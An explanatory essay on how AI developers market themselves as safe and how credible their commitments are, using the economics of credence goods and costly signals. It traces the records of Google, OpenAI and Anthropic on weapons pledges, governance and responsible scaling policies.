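# AI companies that present themselves as the safe and ethical choice: their claims, their credibility and how the public responds

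## How an AI company sells itself as the safe choice

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its main American rivals are Google, whose DeepMind lab builds Gemini; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese companies such as Moonshot sell nearly as capable models at much lower prices.

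Safety positioning means presenting a company as safer or more ethical than its rivals, whether or not it deserves the reputation, in order to win customers, investors, staff or public support. AI companies have good reason to compete on something besides performance because they sell similar products. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long and that prices have collapsed. *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, written by Eadicicco and Goldman for CNN in February 2026, summarized Anthropic's message to customers as "We're the good guys."

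### Who the claim is for

Consumers are the most visible audience, though they bring some developers little revenue. Business clients supply more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Individual users still matter to the company because people who like Claude press their employers to buy it, so advertising to households can also lead to corporate contracts. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It described individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine," a phrase quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

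Business customers want a narrower kind of safety. A bank needs a model that follows instructions, protects the bank's confidential information and resists users who try to trick it into producing something harmful. Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that clients in finance and health care had pushed the software company Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

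Anthropic presents itself to investors as a responsible steward of AI. The founders' letter in its S-1 calls it "a deeply values-driven organization," and the company describes the share sale itself as a step toward reducing AI's dangers, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* recounts. Shareholders who accept this may also agree to leave oversight of the business with the seven founders, as Anthropic asks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* counts that request among the filing's paradoxes. But investors also want growth, and Anthropic had to concede that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less constrained rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, complains that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make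 real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors got a weaker version of the claim than the public did.

Staff and policymakers can matter as much as buyers. A reputation for careful development probably makes it easier to hire the best researchers, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). It can also help a company influence regulation. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed the state transparency laws that the company backed in California, New York and Illinois, and has argued that AI companies should have more separation of power and accountability than private firms usually do. But David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated company, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

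### Five promises under one word

In this marketing, "safety" covers several largely unrelated promises. A company may promise to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, or to limit misuse by blocking customers who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It may refuse military or surveillance work for any customer, a refusal known as a red line. It may also promise to protect users' privacy or to carry no advertising.

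A company can keep one kind of safety commitment and drop another. The CNN article covers two events from a single week in February 2026: the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic gave up its ethical restrictions, and Anthropic loosened its core safety policy. The first concerned what customers may do with a finished model, and the second concerned the conditions the company sets for its own growth. A reader who treats both simply as "safety" could easily conclude that Anthropic had stood firm or that it had given in, depending on which story they saw first.

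How much a promise costs also depends on the company making it. Amodei told Kahn that companies that depend on consumers' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive, and that selling to businesses avoids this. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that Anthropic gives up much less revenue by promising not to carry advertising than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would. The promise is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's business model than of its ethics.

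Customers will pay for some of these promises and perhaps not for others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Its main example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. In the model, the provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies then add safety training of their own and compete for travelers. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit, because having fewer accidents than its competitors gives each one an advantage. The provider may spend too little, because the fee returns only part of the value its spending creates for everyone downstream.

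Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and expressly leaves out catastrophic risks, where the incentive to pay for safety looks weaker still. A travel agency that buys from a reckless developer would suffer no more from a global disaster than one that buys elsewhere, so it has little commercial reason to pay extra. Anthropic replies that work on the two kinds of risk overlaps, because research into how to make a model follow human intentions, or into why it produces a given answer, helps with both. Amodei speaks of "synergies." That may well be true of much of the research, but it is harder to believe that delaying a profitable model would serve both purposes.

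### Why buyers cannot check

Economists sort products by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can judge before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this category in 1973, and car repair is the standard example. The car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed a new part or a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk.

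AI models fit the category of credence goods fairly well even in ordinary use. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) observes that users see the price and the speed, but often can't see how reliable the answers are or what the later consequences of a mistake will be. A promise to prevent catastrophe fits the category much better, because the only visible sign of success is that no catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer runs a 0.5 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one runs 2 percent. If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, five years without an accident should raise the probability that it is careful only from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

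Markets like this tend to go wrong when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Buyers pay an average price for both, so the better sellers lose their reward for being better. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Voluntary disclosure is only a partial remedy. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), which simulates such a market with human users, points out that the seller of a poor system that scores well on one accuracy test has good reason to publish that score.

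An AI company shares part of its reputation with the whole industry. Customers observe the good name of a company or an industry more readily than the quality of a single product, so developers who take fewer precautions benefit from their competitors' higher standards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as free-riding. Free-riding works against the "race to the top", Anthropic's phrase for the idea that one careful company can push its competitors to adopt better practices. Anthropic also warned in its S-1 that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt them all. Safety positioning appeals to companies partly because it lets them try to build a reputation of their own.

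Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, including that the customer can verify the treatment or hold the seller liable for a bad one. Insurance is a partial equivalent for AI. Some insurers now cover losses from AI systems, which gives them a financial motive to check quality. That motive does not help much with a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurer.

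### When a promise is worth believing

A careless AI developer can describe itself in the same words as a careful one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses this problem in terms of fakeability, meaning how difficult it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for, and treats it as one of several obstacles to getting a signal to mean what it should. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that if developers and countries cannot show one another that they mean no harm, more of them will cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

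The usual way to make such a claim believable is a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for a company without the claimed quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth 3 billion dollars in extra sales, cheaper capital and easier hiring. A company can earn it by promising to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fall behind. A careful company has already built most of those safeguards, so its pause would be short and would cost 1 billion. A careless company would have to build them from nothing while rivals took its customers, at a cost of 5 billion.

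In this example, a reputation for safety is worth 3 billion, and pausing would cost the careful company 1 billion and the careless company 5 billion. The careful company therefore gains 2 billion by promising to pause, while the careless company would lose 2 billion and stays silent. Outsiders can tell the two apart by who makes the promise, without seeing inside either laboratory. This works only while the reputation is worth more than 1 billion and less than 5 billion. At 6 billion, the careless company would also make the promise and keep it, so the public would get its pause but learn nothing about the company's character. The signal also weakens if the pause may never be required. A careless company that sees an even chance of having to pause expects to pay 2.5 billion, less than the reputation is worth, so it would promise too.

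Now let the company withdraw the promise later, after it has collected the 3 billion. Everything then turns on what withdrawal costs.

| Cost of withdrawing the promise | Careful company's best result | Careless company's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal is impossible | Pauses, gains 2 billion | Would lose 2 billion, so makes no promise |
| Nothing | Withdraws, gains 3 billion | Withdraws, gains 3 billion |
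| 2 billion | Pauses, gains 2 billion | Withdraws, gains 1 billion |
| 4 billion | Pauses, gains 2 billion | Would lose 1 billion, so makes no promise |

If a company can withdraw its promise at no cost, both the careful and the careless company will make it, and neither has a financial reason to pause. Once the public understands this, the promise no longer earns anyone a reputation, and the careful company can't use it to prove itself. To deter the careless company from making the promise, withdrawal has to cost more than the 3 billion that the promise brought in. Losing the reputation afterward is not enough by itself, because a company that enjoyed half the benefit before anyone noticed still keeps 1.5 billion.

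When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, it said it had always meant the measures to be flexible and to change as AI evolved. It also argued that if it stopped growing, rivals who cared less about safety could pull ahead. Both points may be sound policy, but a company that reserves the right to revise its commitments can drop them more easily, so outsiders can infer less from them.

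In a 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. They distinguish four kinds. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon, such as a promise to pause development. Sunk costs are paid at the start, as with a large testing facility. Installment costs come later, as with years of continuing inspection. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the company can earn them back, as it might with research that makes models easier to interpret.

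Safety work that also improves the product deserves some suspicion as evidence that an AI company cares about safety, because a careless company would pay for it too. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make the products more useful.

Apple is an example from outside AI. In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and a judge later ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the locked iPhone of one of the killers. The FBI wanted a new version of the phone's operating system with several security features removed. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), calling such software "something we consider too dangerous to create." But Apple said it had handed over the data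 it possessed and would keep obeying valid warrants. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, was among those who attacked the company. Privacy has since become part of Apple's brand, and the company uses it to set itself apart from Google.

Apple's refusal to help the government get into a locked phone persuaded people because it was public and because Apple was harshly criticized before it benefited. But it is weaker proof of Apple's commitment to privacy than its reputation suggests. Apple earned its money from devices and had less use for customers' data than an advertising company does. The government also dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so Apple never faced the penalty for defying a final order.

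### Safety-washing, and how to tell

Safety-washing means claiming to care more about safety than a company's conduct supports. The term is modeled on greenwashing, a classic example of which is a hotel that asks guests to reuse towels for the environment's sake while saving on laundry. *Beware safety washing*, a post on the LessWrong forum, lists forms it might take, such as choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient or showing off a safety team that has little power inside the company. The main harm, according to the post, is that a company has less reason to do safety work if the label alone wins approval.

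Researchers use "safetywashing" in a more technical sense. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests whether scores on common safety benchmarks rise with models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. When they do, a developer can report progress on safety that it would have made anyway by building a bigger model.

The accusation of safety washing is easy to abuse. A commenter on *Beware safety washing* objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody can objectively say that an AI developer is doing safety wrong. The commenter feared that the term would be used to attack people who favor a different approach. The post's author conceded the point.

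A gap between a company's words and its conduct doesn't prove that it is insincere, because sincere companies also fall short. What managers knew when they made the claim is better evidence, but it usually comes out only through leaks or lawsuits. Spending on something that brought no commercial return is some evidence of sincerity. So is a safety team that has delayed a launch against the sales department's wishes, because this shows that the team has real power. How a company breaks a promise matters too. A company that announces the change in advance and accepts a substitute that also constrains it looks more sincere than one that quietly edits a web page the week the promise becomes inconvenient. None of this evidence is conclusive, and a shrewd company could fake the easier kinds.

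*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores developers by comparing what they disclose with what they promised the US government. Anthropic earned credit for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities but none for empowering its trust and safety team, because the outside researchers found no relevant evidence that it had. A company that gets no credit may have neglected the team or may only have published no evidence of its support, and a company could raise its score by publishing more. An inspector with access to the company could find out whether the team was neglected, provided that the company did not choose and pay the inspector, an arrangement that LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns against.

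## Google and OpenAI: the first promises

Outsiders can seldom inspect an AI company, but they can track whether it keeps its promises. Google and OpenAI have the longest records of any frontier developer. Both said they would behave better than an ordinary technology business, then later withdrew or rewrote most of what they had promised.

### "Don't be evil"

When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, its S-1 filing included the *Founders' IPO Letter*, addressed to investors by Larry Page and Sergey Brin. In a short passage headed "Don't be evil," Page and Brin wrote that a company that does good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long term, even if it gave up some short-term gains. This was a prediction about profit as much as a moral promise. They also made the specific claims that Google did not take payment for places in its search results and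 that it labeled its advertisements.

Page and Brin also explained who would look after these values. After the sale, they and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would control 37.6 percent of the votes. New investors would get one vote per share, while many existing shareholders held shares with ten. The founders argued that this arrangement would help Google meet its "responsibility to the world." It protected the motto from impatient shareholders, but it gave nobody the power to hold Page and Brin to it.

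In 2018 Google removed "don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the last line. Employees still cite it when they criticize the company. When Google agreed in April 2026 to supply AI for classified military work, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that the deal violated "don't be evil" on many levels, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

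### The pledge against weapons and surveillance

Google's most specific promise, its AI Principles, came out of a dispute with its own employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google was supplying technology to the program, and in April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter warning that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in AI Business, 2018). Dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and it published the principles within days, according to AP.

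Google's principles listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions.

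The wording left Google a good deal of discretion. The weapons clause covered only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and software that picks out vehicles in drone footage arguably falls outside it. Google could go ahead with a harmful technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue. It also said, near the top, that it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

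Still, the pledge may have led Google to give up business. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the job required, so it may have expected to lose and cited its principles as a more flattering reason to withdraw.

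On February 4, 2025, Google rewrote the principles and removed the wording on weapons and surveillance, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google senior vice president James Manyika explained why in a Google post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology on which countless organizations were building, and that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies sharing democratic values should help to support national security.

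The spread of outside frameworks does not explain why Google had to drop the weapons clause. The framework Google uses for its own reporting, from the US standards agency NIST, is a voluntary method of managing risk and bans no particular use. Competition explains the change much better. If the US military is going to buy AI from somebody, Google's refusal changes the supplier and perhaps makes the product worse. But the Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too, and Google made the pledge anyway. The new text kept a commitment to international law and human rights and the test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, but it replaced two prohibitions with Google's own judgment.

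The change soon had practical effects. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to all defense personnel, and in April 2026 Google agreed to let it use the models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." More than 600 employees had signed a letter against such a deal, arguing mainly that Google could not know how the military was using the technology on classified work. The contract states that the AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told reporters that the "not intended" phrase has no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google replied that it had only extended an existing agreement and still shared the consensus against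 those two uses.

Several employees left over the deal. A director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Kirsch resigned in October, as did Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The safety researcher Alex Turner, who resigned in June, said that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis maintained that the AI principles "haven't changed," but Google's latest responsibility report (2026) describes them as updated the year before. The classified contract reduces the 2018 pledge to a statement of intent that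 Google has no power to enforce.

### OpenAI's founding and its Charter

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The public announcement that December (OpenAI, 2015) did not mention Google. It described a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Amazon's cloud business and other donors committed $1 billion.

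In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, meaning that it was obliged to put humanity's interests first. It also said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

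It would be hard to hold OpenAI to the offer. OpenAI would decide which rival was safety-conscious enough and estimate the odds, and the parties would settle the terms case by case. OpenAI also argued in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which gave it a reason not to slow down. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company has never publicly invoked the clause. Two months earlier, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* without repeating the offer. He did expect periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but this is a much looser commitment. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but did not mention the Charter.

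### GPT-2 and the end of openness

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version. It warned that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the caution was publicity, and complained that OpenAI was getting headlines about an AI too dangerous to release while other scientists could not check its results.

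The release could not settle whether OpenAI was worried or seeking publicity. The company had no product to sell at the time, so it lost very little by waiting nine months, and either motive could have led it to do the same. In OpenAI's favor, it gave outside research groups early access to study misuse, and it eventually published the model. Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry was "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it led the company to discover iterative deployment, the practice of releasing stronger systems step by step so that society can adjust. This is a generous reading, since most software companies also make their money by releasing improved versions one after another.

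OpenAI's promise of openness did not last much longer. From 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing competition as well as safety. It has since published the weights of some models, but not of its strongest. Its Charter had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing. Safety was a respectable reason for secrecy that also suited OpenAI's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced its decisions.

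### The for-profit arm and the firing of Sam Altman

Training large models cost far more than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first, and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for profits capped at 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion. Microsoft did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board.

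That board fired Altman on a Friday in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors, and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. In between, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Eadicicco and Goldman attribute the firing to fear that Altman was moving too fast to be safe. OpenAI rejects that explanation. According to the company's summary, a law firm it hired to investigate concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified at a 2026 trial about concerns over his truthfulness.

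On either account, the directors had full legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive but could not enforce the decision. He kept the job, and most of them left the board.

### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the firing, in July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." Other former staff told reporters that the company often turned down requests for a fraction of the promised amount. OpenAI answered that it was spreading the team's members across its research groups so that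 safety work would reach more of the company.

This promise included a number, which should have made it easy to check, but OpenAI never published figures for the team's share. The number was also less impressive than it sounded, because it referred to OpenAI's computing power in mid-2023. If that total grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

### The 2025 restructuring

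In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company, with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. Its first plan, that December, would have left the nonprofit that controlled the company as a shareholder without control. Opponents wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the public was the nonprofit's legal beneficiary, and that the nonprofit would breach its duty to the public by giving up control. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

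The final version took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. Eadicicco and Goldman were therefore wrong to write that Altman had freed the company of its nonprofit overseer. The Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent. The restructuring also removed the profit cap. OpenAI argues that the new structure lets it raise capital and attract talent while keeping the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

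Critics doubt that the OpenAI Foundation will ever overrule the company it oversees. In October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card* counted eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. To put the mission ahead of the company, those nine would have to overrule a board they belong to. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

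The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable shareholder, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held, according to the figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It received its new shares only that October, so the 2026 figure will be a fairer test of its giving.

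OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. In its tax filing for 2023, the company aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," but it has since removed both "safely" and the clause about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit governance, told Fortune (2026) that without any reference to safety, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. His concern is reasonable, though the one-sentence mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter did not include "safely" either. The clause about financial return is a greater loss, because it had been the reason for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit.

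### Who could hold the companies to their word

| Promise | Outsider with power to enforce it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil" (Google, 2004) | None | Survives as a phrase |
| No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance (Google, 2018) | None | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
| Nonprofit control (OpenAI, 2015) | Two state attorneys general | In force, with nearly identical boards |
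| Open research (OpenAI, 2015) | None | Abandoned for the strongest models |
| Stop competing and assist a safer rival (OpenAI, 2018) | None | In the Charter, missing from the 2026 principles |
| Cap on investors' profits (OpenAI, 2019) | Two state attorneys general, indirectly | Abolished in October 2025 |
| A fifth of computing power for safety (OpenAI, 2023) | None | Team disbanded in May 2024 |

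Nonprofit control is the only one of OpenAI's major promises that outsiders could legally enforce, and it is the one that survived in recognizable form. The attorneys general preserved only part of it, but OpenAI had to drop a plan that its investors would have been happy with. Donors were less able to protect it. Musk sued in 2024, demanding up to $134 billion, on the ground that OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so nobody ruled on whether the promise was binding. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that his donations came without conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, the rival OpenAI had been founded to counter (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

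At Google, only the employees enforced the promises. They succeeded in 2018 but failed in 2026, when their letter had far fewer signatures. By then OpenAI and xAI had agreed to classified work, which probably made refusing look more expensive and less useful to Google's managers.

There is little sign that either company lost customers by breaking these promises. Someone who asks Gemini for a recipe gets the same answer whether or not the model also runs on a military network. Investors seem to have preferred that OpenAI break its promises. The $6.6 billion round came about five months after OpenAI disbanded its safety team, on terms that rewarded the company for dropping its promise to cap profits. By May 2026 it was worth $852 billion.

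The penalty the companies did face was losing staff, which is hard to value in money. OpenAI's largest loss was probably the seven people who left to found Anthropic, which now competes with both companies for customers who want a careful supplier.

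## Anthropic and the promise to pause

Seven people left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. The others were Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Several had helped build GPT-3 or work out the scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data.

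Amodei has since said in interviews that the group expected scaling to keep working, and thought that a company building such powerful systems had to work on safety from the start. They doubted that OpenAI's leaders would do things their way, and decided that starting a company would be more productive than arguing further. He denies that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. This account benefits Anthropic, so it needs support from elsewhere. Jan Leike gave some in 2024, when he resigned from OpenAI with a similar complaint and joined Anthropic.

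### The race to the top

The founders believed in scaling but considered the technology dangerous, so they had to explain why they would build more of it. Their answer is the "race to the top". They argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part, and that a company can influence how it arrives only from near the front, where it can study the most capable models, hire the best researchers and get a hearing from governments. In their view, customers, employees and regulators prefer a developer that visibly takes care, so when one company adopts a good practice, the others must copy it or look worse. Once they do, the first company loses its advantage and has to find something better.

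If this is right, rivals should adopt Anthropic's safety measures, including the expensive ones, soon after Anthropic does. But if companies take their standard from the most careful among them, they will also feel free to relax when that company does.

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of documents like the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's September 2023 rules linking its models' capabilities to required safeguards. In its own assessment of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some rivals added filters against requests for help with bioweapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such a framework.

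Anthropic can't take all the credit. It developed the policy with advice from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) mentions consulting with several parties on the idea. The British government was also asking developers for such policies in autumn 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them. Some of the 11 would probably have written a framework even if Anthropic had never existed.

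Rivals have also copied the loopholes. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025.

Anthropic made a larger commercial sacrifice before it had a product. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the consumer market. Nobody copied Anthropic's restraint, and the race began anyway. The record therefore fits a modest version of the argument, that one company's example can spread measures its rivals can adopt without giving up much commercially, such as publishing a framework, testing for dangerous knowledge and filtering some requests.

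### What the directors and trustees could compel

Anthropic has offered its legal structure as evidence that it will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must weigh that purpose, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, against profit, so a shareholder who sued over a decision to delay a profitable model would have a weak case.

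But the law does not require the directors to delay anything. It protects them as long as they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Before Anthropic's shares were on the stock market, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock could sue over how the directors had balanced competing interests. Customers and the public could not. OpenAI took the same legal form in 2025, so a buyer cannot use the form to judge which of the two companies is more careful.

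The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, is more unusual. It began with five trustees, who had no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, starting with one and rising to a majority of the board as time passed and the company raised money. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with ARC Evals and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

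Once the trust had a majority of the board seats, it could change the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. It could not order a pause in training or veto a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the board only had to consult it on such changes. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also rewrite the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic described as a safety valve for an experimental design. These limits already existed before the founders sought voting control in the 2026 share offering.

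OpenAI's directors had more direct power over Sam Altman in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees ever had over Amodei, but they could not keep him out for a week. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if staff and investors sided with the founders. The trust is still useful because its members can object without losing money, but only if they are willing to start a fight they might lose.

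### The promise of 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it could give some information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own.

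Each level required safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject without getting help that could lead to a catastrophe. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models." It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep access to existing models during that time.

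Anthropic built a margin into its tests so that they would catch a dangerous model before its training went too far. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests would raise an alarm at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm in one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger level by a factor of about 1.5.

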